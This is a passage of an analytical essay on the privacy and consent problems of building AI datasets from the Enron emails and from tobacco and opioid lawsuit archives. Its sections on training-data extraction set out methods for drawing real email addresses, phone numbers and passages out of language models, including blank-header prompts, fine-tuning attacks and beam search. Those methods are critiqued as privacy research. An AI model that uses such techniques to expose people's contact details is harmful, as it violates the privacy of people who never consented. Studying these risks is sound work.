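The benchmark keeps real names, email addresses, job titles and working relationships. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that synthetic content should "not be equated with anonymized data" and that the invented messages should not be read as statements by the people named. A fabricated email under a real name creates a risk that the original archive did not. For example, the invented to-do lists include tasks for "Raptor", the name of a group of financial vehicles that Enron used to hide losses. Someone who found these files without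 knowing they were invented could misunderstand the work of Kaminski, one of Enron's internal critics.

Real names add almost nothing to the test. An agent that can file emails about three projects for Vince Kaminski can do the same for an invented manager. Invented names might make the test fairer, because some models may have learned about Enron's executives in pre-training and could guess which people are important without reading the emails.

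*EmailBench* has a second source of data from people. Singh and colleagues chose its tasks using counts of what people had asked a prototype assistant for Outlook, Microsoft's email program, to do. They write that their files don't establish how Microsoft collected or de-identified the underlying records. The counts are unlikely to reveal much about any one user, but it is odd that the origin of Microsoft's own recent data is harder to establish than that of the much older Enron emails.

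### Why developers keep returning to Enron

Copyright is one explanation for the use of the Enron emails in AI. The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argues in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018) that the risk of lawsuits pushes developers towards "biased, low-friction data", meaning data that is easy to get and legally safe even if it is unrepresentative. The Enron emails are a leading example. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, large companies can build their own datasets, as Facebook does, or buy them, as IBM does, while newcomers use whatever is already available. In a passage quoted in Authors Alliance's *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI* (2018), Levendowski points out that the emails come from a Texas energy company with an "institutionalized unethical culture", and that researchers have used them specifically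 to study gender bias and power.

Levendowski's remedy is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. If developers could rely on it, they could train on better material. Fast Forward Labs' *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a reply to an early version of the argument, accepts the legal analysis but doubts that the remedy would reduce bias much. Recent textbooks, for example, may be no less biased than Wikipedia.

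The more basic difficulty with email is that companies don't publish it. Fair use can make it safer to copy books and articles because they are already published. EleutherAI relied on fair use to include Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 books, in the Pile, but the only company email in the Pile was Enron's. Fair use also settles a question between the developer and the copyright owner, who in Martin's case would usually be his employer, so it doesn't help Joan. Levendowski's argument explains why a poor dataset became popular, but a developer who followed the advice would still have no better source of email.

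In *Outlier and collapse*, Zimmer (2026) asks why theft, scandal and fraud lie behind so many prominent training sets. Zimmer links Enron's fall to model collapse, in which models get worse from training on the output of earlier models, and suggests that both Enron and such a model were poisoned by their own picture of reality. The comparison is strained because Enron's executives deliberately deceived other people, which a deteriorating model does not do. But the question about origins is a good one. Most of the Pile did not come from a scandal, and 12 of its 22 components pass all three of EleutherAI's tests. The pattern appears where the text is private or for sale. Books3 came from a private file-sharing site, and the Enron emails came from a collapsed company. Researchers see email from companies that can no longer keep it private, because healthy companies do not release theirs.

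In *Still on Dial-Up* (2025), Craig Ball, a Texas lawyer and computer forensics expert who worked for plaintiffs suing Enron, lists four conditions behind the release of the Enron emails: a spectacular collapse, a bankruptcy that left no business to protect, a regulator willing to publish internal mail, and a legal environment without modern privacy law. He doubts they will ever coincide again.

Ball nevertheless argues that the archive is too old for the legal software industry to keep using. The emails predate smartphones, Slack and linked attachments, so a program that searches them well may fail on the files that lawyers handle today. He is clearly right about that industry, but the objection is weaker for a project like ART·E, because much of the task is reading ordinary English.

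Consent plays no part in Ball's case against Enron, and he counts the archive's lawfulness among its virtues. This leads him somewhere uncomfortable. In his own university teaching he uses the emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, because they are more recent and come with their attachments. He says openly that these were stolen and that using them is "ethically and legally fraught". If the only thing wrong with Enron is that it is old, a newer theft is an improvement. His proposals for the industry are better: synthetic mail, government emails released under freedom-of-information laws, and cleaned-up messages from companies willing to donate them. (His example of synthetic mail, the Avocado collection, in fact consists of real messages from a defunct company.)

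### The case for keeping it

Researchers who defend using the archive reply that they have nothing else like it. *EnronQA* (2025), a benchmark for answering questions about private documents, draws on 103,638 emails from 150 inboxes, which its creators call unmatched in size among open collections of this kind. *CorporateBench*, a newer benchmark, attributes the shortage to companies' reluctance to share internal communications and to synthetic datasets being too simple. Singh and colleagues concede, for example, that the 65 messages in *EmailBench* don't reproduce the difficulty of searching a working mailbox, whereas ART·E trained on inboxes with tens of thousands of messages.

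The best example comes from privacy research. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) is meant for developing search engines that find relevant documents without revealing sensitive ones. It builds on 1,702 Enron emails that earlier researchers had sorted into 53 categories, two of which are used to identify personal information. The collection uses Enron emails because they are real, free and not under a restrictive licence. A search engine meant to keep Joan's diagnosis out of its results needs to be tested on emails like the one Martin sent, because made-up ones may be too easy to spot.

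This is a strong argument for letting researchers test some systems on real mail. It is a much weaker argument for including the emails in the Pile, where they were a tiny part of the data that other developers left out, or for using real names in *EmailBench*. It also doesn't show that the mail has to be open to everyone. Open access is valuable because it lets other researchers check a result, but it also lets anyone else read the emails.

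The scarcity also weakens the defenders' case somewhat. *EnronQA* includes questions about messages from outsiders, and one of its examples names a JPMorgan employee who had written to Enron about a routine matter. JPMorgan would probably not release its own mailboxes for a public benchmark, and this employee's email is in one only because Enron had a copy.

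## What language models reproduce from the Enron emails

Since at least 2019, researchers have tried to get language models to reproduce Enron emails from their training data. They usually use these emails because they can check the results. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a model reproduced an email address from that data or made it up. If the model was trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes the Enron emails, they can look the address up in those emails.

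The Enron emails are one of at least two public collections that are rich in personal information and known to be in a training set. Another is mC4, a collection of web pages from which Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, took names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, therefore exaggerate when they call Enron the only one. But researchers still have a reason to use Enron, because results on it are easier to compare with earlier ones.

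In 2019 Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on Enron emails for *The Secret Sharer* and got it to reproduce some of the credit card and social security numbers in them. Three years later Huang and colleagues distinguished between two ways a model might reveal an email address, and much of the later work depends on this distinction. The model might continue a passage from its training data with the address that originally followed, or it might produce the address when given only the person's name. The models they tested were better at continuing passages. *DecodingTrust*, from 2023, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Enron addresses and recovered far more of them when the prompt included the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. OpenAI had not published either model's training data, and including the domain also makes an address easier to guess.

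### How an extraction test works

The details vary, but a careful test has six steps.

1. The tester searches the training text for items with a recognisable format, such as email addresses, and keeps them as a list of correct answers.
2. The tester writes a prompt. It may contain nothing from the training text, or a person's name, or the opening of a real email.
3. The model continues the prompt, usually many times, because it normally picks each next word partly at random.
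4. A program collects every string in the right format from the continuation and ignores anything the tester typed.
5. The program compares these strings with the list.
6. The tester repeats the experiment on a model that never saw the data, or on people who aren't in it, to find out how many matches come from guessing.

The last step matters because a match doesn't prove that the model memorized the address. Suppose Martin Hale works for Quillmoor and his address is martin.hale@quillmoor.example. Given his name and employer, any model that has learned how companies form addresses could guess this one, even if none of Martin's emails were in its training data. If his address were mh4471@quillmoor.example, a correct answer would be almost impossible unless the model had seen it.

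A stranger who wants to write to Martin gets his address whether the model recalls it or guesses it correctly. But deleting his emails from the training data would prevent only recall, and a correct guess gives the stranger little they couldn't have worked out themselves.

### How many of the addresses are real

Makhlouf and colleagues listed the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original Enron emails and the Pile's copy. They then tested seven models trained on the Pile, with between 70 million and 6 billion parameters, using three kinds of prompt: an email header with blank fields, a sentence leading up to an address or phone number, and the first twelve words of a real email. Each of the 63 runs used 5,000 prompts, producing 315,000 outputs in total.

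One setting was based on an earlier experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who had reported 245 email addresses from the model GPT-Neo-1.3B. In the new runs, the model produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27, under 2%, were on the list. For phone numbers, the figure was 15 out of 939. A few of the other strings may be real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile, but if a study counts everything that looks like an address, most of what it counts is probably made up.

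The two experiments chose words from the model's predictions differently, and Makhlouf and colleagues mixed prompts for addresses with prompts for phone numbers in each run, so it doesn't follow that only 27 of Zeng's 245 addresses were real. The low number also depends on the kind of prompt, as Makhlouf and colleagues' average counts of real addresses per run show.

| Prompt | GPT-Neo-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | GPT-J-6B |
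|---|---|---|---|
| Blank email header | 172 | 263 | 374 |
| Leading sentence | 27 | 18 | 114 |
| First twelve words of a real email | 163 | 184 | 413 |

The blank header drew out addresses about as well as words from real emails did, probably because the header looks like the start of the emails in the training data. So a user who knew nothing about Enron could get real people's addresses out of these models, though not the address of a particular person.

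Larger models reproduced more real addresses. The four Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so they are a good test of the effect of size. With the blank header, the version with 160 million parameters produced 6 real addresses per run and the version with 1.4 billion produced 263. The share of address-like strings that were real also rose, from 0.3% in the smallest Pythia model to 4.1% in the 1.4-billion version, and was 7.5% in GPT-J.

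Repetition had an even larger effect. An address in an email signature appears in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes those messages. Across all 63 runs, the models produced 1,843 of the real addresses and 1,091 of the phone numbers at least once.

| Times the item appears in the training data | Addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
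| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The steep rise suggests memorization, since guessing alone shouldn't work so much better on addresses that appear more often. But the most repeated addresses probably belong to Enron staff and follow the company's usual pattern, so they may also be easier to guess. Makhlouf and colleagues accept that some matches may be guesses, but count them as leaks because they still reveal a real person's contact details.

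The phone numbers raise a similar doubt. The recovery rate stays at about 1.5% whether a number appears once or as many as five times. This may be luck, because phone numbers in a large office often differ only in their last few digits, so a model that has learned the rest will sometimes produce a real number. Testing the same prompts on a model that wasn't trained on the Enron emails would have helped to settle this, but all seven models were trained on the Pile.

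None of this directly measures the risk to someone like Joan, because a diagnosis has no fixed format that a program can search for. If models memorize diagnoses the way they memorize addresses, models of this size are unlikely to reproduce one mentioned in a single email. The risk would be higher if Martin's message were quoted throughout a long chain of replies.

### Recall or a good guess

Luo and colleagues argue that most reported leaks of this kind are not memory at all. They measure how much of the correct answer the prompt already contains. For an email address, they ignore punctuation, capitals and the domain's ending, and find the longest run of characters that the prompt shares with each half of the address:

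cue score = (longest match with the part before the @ + longest match with the domain) ÷ (length of the part before the @ + length of the domain)

If the prompt contains Martin's full name and his employer's name, the score for martin.hale@quillmoor.example is (10 + 9) ÷ (10 + 9) = 1, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model memorised the address. Luo and colleagues treat a correct answer as evidence of memorisation only if the score is low.

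The main tests used mGPT, a family of multilingual models, and the web pages in mC4. When given the text that came just before each address in training, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 527 addresses, about 1% of those tried. The average cue score was 0.90 for these and 0.50 for the failures, and almost none of the correct answers scored below 0.5. When given a person's name, sometimes with a phone number, the model reproduced 172 addresses. Of these, 143 were at Gmail, where people often use their own names in their addresses.

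Their best evidence comes from addresses that were not in the training data. At the same cue score, the model completed these almost as often as addresses it had seen. If it had been completing many of the addresses from memory, it should have done clearly better on those from the training data.

The paper also reports a smaller test on Enron with GPT-J-6B. The model reproduced 333 addresses when given the preceding text (0.95%) and 28 when given a name (0.21%). Half of those 28 were at general email services such as Hotmail. The 333 had an average cue score of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for the addresses it failed to reproduce, so again the prompts often revealed much of the answer.

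The argument is convincing for the web pages but weaker for Enron, where Luo and colleagues report no comparison with unseen addresses. A high cue score also doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model can memorise an address that it could have guessed. The score can even be high for an address that nobody could guess. If Martin's address were mh4471@quillmoor.example, the same prompt would share one character with the part before the @ and all nine letters of the domain. The score would be (1 + 9) ÷ (6 + 9) = 0.67, so a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude a correct answer that the model had clearly memorised. Correct answers with low scores are therefore good evidence of memorisation, but their absence is weaker evidence against it.

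The two studies of GPT-J differ more in how they describe their results than in the numbers. Luo and colleagues extracted 333 real Enron addresses, and Makhlouf and colleagues got an average of 374 per run from the blank header. The blank header contains no names or companies, which counts somewhat against the view that cues explain nearly everything. Luo and colleagues tried something similar by asking mGPT for lists of email addresses. They generated 20,000 outputs per language, found 140 real addresses from the largest model and called the leakage negligible.

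Both results can be right. The Enron emails are much more repetitive than most of the web, and a blank header looks more like an email than a request for a list does. But a model that has learned Enron's address format could also produce some real employees' addresses by combining common first names and surnames, with no help from the prompt, and neither study rules that out.

### Whole passages

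Guessing is a much less likely explanation when a model reproduces a long passage. For *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) took the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of 10,000 Enron emails. They gave Pythia models the first half of each passage and measured how likely the models were to produce the second half.

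In the usual version of this test, the model always picks the most probable next token, and the tester checks whether the output matches the original exactly. This misses passages that the model would produce only some of the time. Cooper and colleagues therefore also multiplied together the probabilities of all 50 tokens in the correct continuation, and counted the passage as extractable if the product was at least 0.001, or one success in a thousand attempts. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.87 to meet it (0.87^50 ≈ 0.001).

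| Pythia model | Exact match, always picking the most probable token | Exact match at least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.74% | 1.92% |
| 2.8 billion | 1.81% | 3.53% |
| 6.9 billion | 2.86% | 5.16% |
| 12 billion | 3.84% | 6.52% |

An exact match is still too narrow a test of privacy, since changing a comma in an email doesn't hide what it says. Cooper and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of all continuations that differed from the original by no more than five tokens. There are too many of these to check one by one, so their program kept only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. Including close matches raised the rate for the largest model to 7.80%, which is a minimum because the program can miss some of them.

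They ran the same test on 2,000 emails from a different collection and none counted as extractable, so ordinary office phrasing is unlikely to explain the Enron results. The Enron rate is also much higher than the 1.88% they found for OLMo 2 13B, a model of similar size, on Wikipedia articles from its own training data. They suggest that differences in the data may explain this gap, and note that the Pile kept Enron's many duplicates.

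The studies counted different things, which helps explain why these figures seem to conflict with the claim that models rarely memorise personal data. Luo and colleagues counted a success only when the model's single most probable continuation contained the exact address. Cooper and colleagues accepted any kind of text, including legal disclaimers and newsletters, and their largest model was twice the size of GPT-J. A model can memorise many passages from the Enron emails and still be poor at supplying an address for a given name.

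The test also assumes that someone already has the first half of the email, and anyone who does will usually have the rest. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models retained, but not of what a stranger could get from them. The percentages don't carry over to current systems, because all of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. Developers of current systems may also have removed duplicates or left the emails out of the training data.

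### Bringing back forgotten addresses

In *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker with no genuine private records could use fine-tuning to recover addresses that a model seems to have forgotten. An earlier attack called Janus had recovered such addresses by fine-tuning on genuine private records.

Li and colleagues taught six models 3,000 pairs of names and Enron addresses, then trained them on Wikipedia text so that they gave fewer correct answers. GPT-2 Medium could still produce 42 of 100 test addresses. They had this model generate answers, then fine-tuned it on the 50 to which it assigned the highest probability. It then produced an average of 63 of the 100. Across the six models, the gain was between 6 and 21 addresses.

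A matching model that had never seen the 100 test addresses got 13 of them right both before and after the same changes. This result provides a baseline for guessing, which the other two studies of Enron addresses lack, and shows that earlier exposure to the addresses mattered.

But the fine-tuning doesn't seem to have restored complete addresses from memory. Li and colleagues derived the names from the addresses, much as one might turn "martin.hale" into Martin Hale, so each question already contained most of the answer. When they used invented people with random 12-character addresses, the model produced 1 of 100 addresses before fine-tuning and 1 after. With an earlier version of the method, the success rate for real addresses outside Enron's domain barely rose either, from 46% to 46.7%. Shuffling the names in the fine-tuning data didn't change the average result for GPT-2 Medium.

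A plausible explanation is that the models retained part of the information, such as which people had an Enron address, and that fine-tuning made them more likely to answer in the right format. If so, a correct answer is partly recall and partly a guess.

This evidence does not fully support the paper's warning that "routine model customization can reawaken latent privacy risks". The fine-tuning used examples of people's email addresses, which a company training a model to draft contracts would have no reason to include. Li and colleagues also tried their method after "unlearning", which trains a model to stop giving particular answers, and it recovered almost nothing more. That is modestly good news for people who want their details removed, though even after the stronger version of unlearning, anyone who asked the model directly could still get 32 of the 100 addresses.

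### Real people as test items

These experiments measure a privacy risk by repeatedly trying to extract the contact details of people who never agreed to take part. Makhlouf and colleagues were more careful elsewhere in the same paper, where they used 525 invented conversations, partly "due to ethical considerations", to test whether models can infer someone's age or location from their writing. For extraction they used the real addresses and phone numbers. There is a practical reason for the difference, since a model can't recall an invented person who was never in its training data.

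Luo and colleagues defend their use of real data in an ethics statement, saying that the personal information was already public, that they did not try to identify anyone, and that they report results only in aggregate or anonymised form. Reporting results this way limits the harm, but they also built a collection that links names to email addresses and phone numbers, and kept only cases where they could tell who the details belonged to. Information scattered across web pages is easier to misuse once someone has organised it by person.

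The use of real people is hardest to justify in the fine-tuning study. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the addresses, so they could have invented all 3,000 people. Their random addresses were too unlike real ones to give the same result, but realistic names and addresses at made-up companies would have kept the patterns the method depends on.

Invented data can also work for pre-training if the developer plans ahead. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues planted made-up secrets, or canaries, in the training text and measured how strongly the model memorised them. A developer could do the same with invented staff and their phone numbers, repeating some more often than others. It is too late to do this for Pythia or GPT-J, which are already trained. Novels and Wikipedia articles, which Cooper and colleagues used in their main experiments, can show how much these models memorise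 in general, but not whether they output people's phone numbers.

There is still a reasonable case for some tests on the real emails. The models are already public, many of the addresses stopped working long ago, and reporting that 1,843 addresses were recovered does not by itself expose anyone. The finding about repetition also gives developers a reason to remove duplicates before training. But removing duplicates mainly protects people in future datasets. It does little for the people in the Enron archive, because others have already downloaded the models trained on the Pile.

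## Tobacco lawsuit documents in document-reading benchmarks

Businesses want software that can read scanned documents, such as invoices, forms and job applications. Researchers have trained and tested much of this software on the internal files of US tobacco companies. Those files became public because of lawsuits, and they contain personal details of staff, job applicants and people who had only written to a company.

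### From a settlement to a benchmark

In the 1990s most US states sued the tobacco industry, largely to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998 ended dozens of these lawsuits. It required the companies to pay billions of dollars and to place their internal documents from the cases in a public depository in Minnesota and on websites. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gathers the documents in its Industry Documents Library, which it set up in 2002. The library's tobacco section has grown to about 17.7 million documents, according to Glantz in *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library*.

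The purpose was to expose how the companies had behaved, and historians have made good use of the files. In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) describe the College of Tobacco Knowledge, a series of sixteen conferences at which an industry group taught spokespeople and allies to dispute the link between smoking and cancer. Its "dean" told the last class not to repeat what they heard there.

But the companies also handed over many documents that had nothing to do with deception. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes the question "Why did I find my name on a document in your library?" The answer is that a tobacco company turned over the document, such as a letter from a consumer, during a lawsuit.

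The people named in the files have some protection. According to the library's *Redacted Documents* page, the companies may black out anyone's social security number, home address or date of birth. They may also black out the names of their own employees, employees' families and consumers if the document links those names to, for example, medical information. Job applicants and outside scientists don't clearly get this extra protection. Joan wouldn't get it either if Carol worked for a tobacco company, because Joan's employer is only a supplier.

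The library also blacks out social security numbers and medical information itself, so it might catch Joan's diagnosis. It doesn't list dates of birth among the details it redacts. It says it will not remove documents, although its privacy page invites people to ask for removal. Users can also ask the library to check whether a company has redacted more than the rules allow, which is a sensible safeguard against companies that might use other people's privacy to hide their own conduct.

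In 2006, computer scientists packaged about seven million of the documents, some 40 million pages, as a dataset called IIT-CDIP. It became the main source for RVL-CDIP, which Harley and colleagues released in 2015. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 images, most of them the first page of a document, and the task is to sort them into 16 types, such as letter, invoice and résumé. Four smaller datasets also draw wholly or partly on IIT-CDIP or the library behind it. In October 2026, Larson and Leach published *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit that counts the pages with sensitive personal data in RVL-CDIP and the four smaller datasets.

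| Dataset | Main use | Images | With sensitive personal data | Social security numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP | Sorting pages by type | 400,000 | 15,956 | 2,342 |
| DocVQA | Answering questions about a page | 12,767 | 360 | 70 |
| Tobacco3482 | Sorting pages by type | 3,482 | 66 | 9 |
| Tobacco800 | Finding signatures | 1,290 | 12 | 5 |
| FUNSD | Reading forms | 199 | 2 | 2 |

Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP and found that 29 tested document sorting only on documents from tobacco lawsuits. Of these, 23 used no other dataset and six added only Tobacco3482. Two of the other five papers also used private collections that nobody else can check, and three also used US tax forms, which models sort with almost perfect accuracy. Of the 34 papers, 22 pre-trained their models on IIT-CDIP or a dataset derived from it, so their pre-training and test documents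 came from the same source.

The lawsuits also left RVL-CDIP with defects that make it a poor test. Larson and Leach found that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet the best published model scores 98.8%, a score it can reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, partly because the same paper was scanned more than once. Lawyers had also stamped most pages with identification codes, and a program using only these codes sorted 69% of pages correctly. People's private details were therefore circulating to support a benchmark that can no longer show which of the leading models is better.

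### What the audit found

To find the personal data, Larson and Leach relied on a team of nine people, led by Larson, who had looked through the pages for an earlier study and marked eleven kinds of sensitive detail. The team marked home addresses but not business addresses, and left out names, which appear on almost every letterhead and distribution list. They did not hire online crowd workers, partly because that would have shown the details to many more strangers.

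The 15,956 affected pages are 4.0% of RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach give separate figures for résumés, based on an earlier sample of the test set.

| Detail | Number in RVL-CDIP | Share of test résumés with it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 12,800 | 43.6% |
| Place of birth | 6,125 | 19.9% |
| Marital or family status | 4,228 | 11.4% |
| Citizenship or nationality | 2,647 | 8.9% |
| Social security number | 2,342 | 7.7% |

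RVL-CDIP has 25,000 pages labelled as résumés. If the sample is typical, these résumés contain about four fifths of both the social security numbers and the dates of birth. The team also marked 3,908 home addresses, 1,801 home telephone numbers, 60 statements about someone's health and 43 religious affiliations. Some pages are scans of driving licences and social security cards.

These counts are probably a little low, because two people checked only about half of RVL-CDIP and Larson checked the rest alone. Annotators agreed closely (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.918, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the team measured this on two of the smaller datasets. The 4.0% also can't be applied to the seven million documents in IIT-CDIP, because Harley and colleagues chose equal numbers of each type and so probably included far more résumés than a random sample would.

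Automated searches would have missed many of these details. Larson and Leach tested the open-source detector Presidio and three commercial ones, from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on the text of 1,773 annotated documents.

| Detector | Documents with a social security number that it missed | Documents with a date of birth that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 3% | Not supported |
| Google DLP | 7% | 18% |
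| Amazon Comprehend | 23% | Not supported |
| Microsoft Azure | 30% | Not supported |

At Microsoft's rate, a clean-up of RVL-CDIP would leave about 700 social security numbers. The detectors often depend on a nearby label such as "SSN", so they can miss a number in a table whose heading is far above it, or one that a scientist typed in brackets after a name. Seven of the eleven kinds of detail could not be detected by any of the four. Some can find an address, for example, but can't tell a home from an office. Larger language models may help, but a 2026 study of several, cited by Larson and Leach, found that they did worse on social security numbers than a simple pattern search.

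### Replacing the personal data

Larson and Leach replaced each personal detail with an invented one, rather than covering it with the usual black or white box. They call this synthetic replacement. Their software erases the original text and fills the gap with paper texture copied from around it. It then chooses the closest match from 19 typefaces, measures the size, thickness and slope of the surrounding print, and writes a new value in the same format. It also adds specks and faint lines so that the new text looks scanned. If the same birth date appears twice on a page, both copies get the same replacement, and an invented postcode matches the state beside it.

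Invented values have two advantages over a box. A DocVQA question about a date still has an answer if the page shows a different date, provided someone updates the answer key. Invented values also help hide any real ones the annotators missed, because a reader can't assume that a plausible social security number is genuine. Details without a standard format, such as signatures and statements about health, make up 3.8% of the marked areas, and the software replaces them with a blank.

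To test whether the changes affected the benchmark, Larson and Leach made three altered copies of each of 445 résumés, one with black boxes, one with white boxes and one with synthetic replacements. They ran the originals and the copies through DiT, a model that sorts pages by their image alone. Its prediction was the same for all versions of every résumé. Its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by an average of 0.0036 with black boxes, 0.0022 with white boxes and 0.0024 with synthetic replacements. The largest drop was about 0.30, on a page where the changes covered about 3% of the area.

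The personal data had no research value for this task, because an applicant's real birth date doesn't help a model recognise that a page is a résumé. Harley and colleagues could have covered these details with plain white boxes in 2015 without making RVL-CDIP any less useful.

Larson and Leach are more forgiving. They say that almost none of the problems they report were "reasonably discoverable in 2015", because most began to matter only when models became very accurate. That is a fair defence of the wrong labels and duplicates, but not of the dates of birth, which appear on more than two in five of the test résumés. Anyone who had looked through a few dozen would have noticed them. Removing them from 400,000 pages would have taken a lot of work, but the builders could have started with the résumés or left that category out.

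The test was small and covered only one category and one model, which doesn't read text. It found no changes in 445 attempts, but the true rate for similar résumés could still be as high as about 0.7% (3 ÷ 445, a standard estimate of the upper limit). Larson and Leach later provided some indirect evidence about other models by training eleven of them on the altered pages with the original labels. DiT reached 92.8% accuracy, against a published 92.1%, and LayoutLMv3, which uses text as well as images, reached 94.8%, against 95.4%. Differences in training and text recognition could explain these gaps, so the comparison can't rule out a small effect, but a large one seems unlikely.

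The result also applies only to sorting pages. A program that extracts birth dates from forms must be trained on dates, although invented ones may well be good enough. A historian studying whom the tobacco companies hired might need the real details.

Synthetic replacement doesn't make the people in the files anonymous. An altered résumé still shows the applicant's name, education and career. The replacement protects well against identity theft, but it does very little for someone who doesn't want others to know they once applied to a cigarette company.

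Larson and Leach also can't withdraw the original datasets, which remain available. They don't publish a list of where the sensitive details are, since that would help thieves find them. But each altered page keeps its original file name, so anyone with both versions can find the details by comparing them, as with the cleaned copies of the Enron emails. They admit that they are less confident than they would like that the benefits outweigh this risk. I think they do, because the originals were already easy to search and most researchers will no longer have a reason to download them.

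Larson and Leach cleaned the five smaller datasets but left a bigger gap by not cleaning IIT-CDIP itself, the seven million documents that many developers use for pre-training. A developer who switches to the clean version of RVL-CDIP may still start from a model trained on the original pages and the social security numbers in them.

### Job applicants and scientists

Most of the affected pages are ordinary paperwork. For much of the twentieth century, US employers used social security numbers to identify staff, and job applicants routinely gave their age, marital status and place of birth. The résumé category also includes business cards, executive biographies and the short biographies that scientists attached to grant applications, some of which were probably addressed to the tobacco industry.

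The settlement gave the public good reason to see what tobacco companies knew about cancer and how they sold cigarettes to young people, but not to see job applicants' home addresses. Rejected applicants had done nothing that needed exposing, unlike executives who approved misleading advertisements and could at least expect to answer for them one day. The applicants also had no part in negotiating the settlement between the states and the companies.

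Scientists are a harder case. If a researcher took tobacco money and then published reassuring studies, the public has a strong interest in knowing the researcher's name, the payment and the research. Blacking out every name would protect the people the settlement was meant to expose. But this doesn't justify disclosing the researcher's social security number.

Larson and Leach write that the people in the files did not consent to their use in machine learning, and that their consent "can no longer be obtained". They are right in practice, because the documents go back to about the 1950s, many of the people must have died, and the addresses are decades out of date. Someone could still, in principle, trace a person who applied for a job in 2000.

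### Opioid testimony

The UCSF library has since added documents from the drug, chemical, food and fossil fuel industries, and AI researchers have begun to use those too. Its opioid collections come from lawsuits and investigations involving companies that made or sold the painkillers. The library warns that its documents may still contain personal information about patients, employees and others.

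Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, used the opioid files to build WitnessSim, a program that lets junior lawyers practise questioning a difficult witness. It simulates a deposition, in which lawyers question someone under oath before a trial. They randomly sampled 300 of 1,169 deposition and trial transcripts and based a simulated witness on each. The program describes the witness's state with six numbers, including composure, knowledge and agreeableness, and adjusts them after every question. For example, composure falls under pressure. A language model then writes an answer that fits the numbers.

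In one test, the researchers created cooperative, evasive and combative versions of each witness. In another, they pressed the cooperative versions to accept personal blame, and 297 of the 300 avoided a full admission. These invented answers to serious accusations were based on the testimony of people who had not agreed to this use.

Some of the simulated answers were convincing. Three lawyers compared short passages of real and simulated testimony without knowing which was which. Two did not consistently prefer the real version. The third, who had worked on deposition simulators, picked it in 45 of 50 cases and called the other five a tie. Realistic answers are good for training lawyers, but they could harm a witness if someone passed them off as real. The paper's impact statement covers errors that might mislead legal professionals but doesn't mention the witnesses, although one of the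 paper's charts includes a witness's name.

Witnesses have a weaker claim to privacy than job applicants, because they knew they were speaking on the record and the public should be able to read what company officials said about opioids under oath. That doesn't make them suitable characters for a training exercise. Vetticaden and colleagues needed real transcripts to check how realistic their program was, but lawyers could practise just as well on an invented witness and case.

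### A search tool for 150 million pages

INDRA, the search tool that Akselrad and Proctor describe, is much closer to the purpose of the settlement. It uses Anthropic's Claude to answer questions about the UCSF library and several similar archives. Chatbots can't normally open these files, so Akselrad and Proctor copied about 150 million pages into a form that a language model can read. A user chooses the documents, Claude analyses them, and a separate program checks each quotation against the source text.

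Akselrad and Proctor used INDRA to trace how the makers of paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller, promoted an added vomiting agent as a safety feature after company scientists had warned that it would act too late to save lives. The tool also compares company files with the funding that scientists declare in journals, which can reveal undeclared payments. Company documents were made public for this kind of research, which depends on real names.

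But INDRA's coverage can't be limited to people who deserve the attention. Its index has 95 million linked items, including people, places and organisations. Anyone could already search the UCSF library for a name, but INDRA makes it easier to connect what several documents reveal about the same person. Akselrad and Proctor discuss the tool's limitations at length, including its tendency to treat dishonest memos as true, but they don't discuss the privacy of people who had no role in the companies' decisions.

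They also report that Claude once recalled the identification number of a real tobacco document they had not given it, and conclude that the document was in its training data. The document was a 1971 letter from a set that lawyers and historians have written about extensively, so Claude may have learned the number from their work. The incident is weak evidence about whether Claude remembers an unknown applicant's résumé.

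INDRA compares its copy with the source archives every night, so if UCSF removes someone's details, the change could reach INDRA quickly. Copies of RVL-CDIP that researchers downloaded years ago have no such link to the UCSF library.

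## The Epstein files and the models built from them

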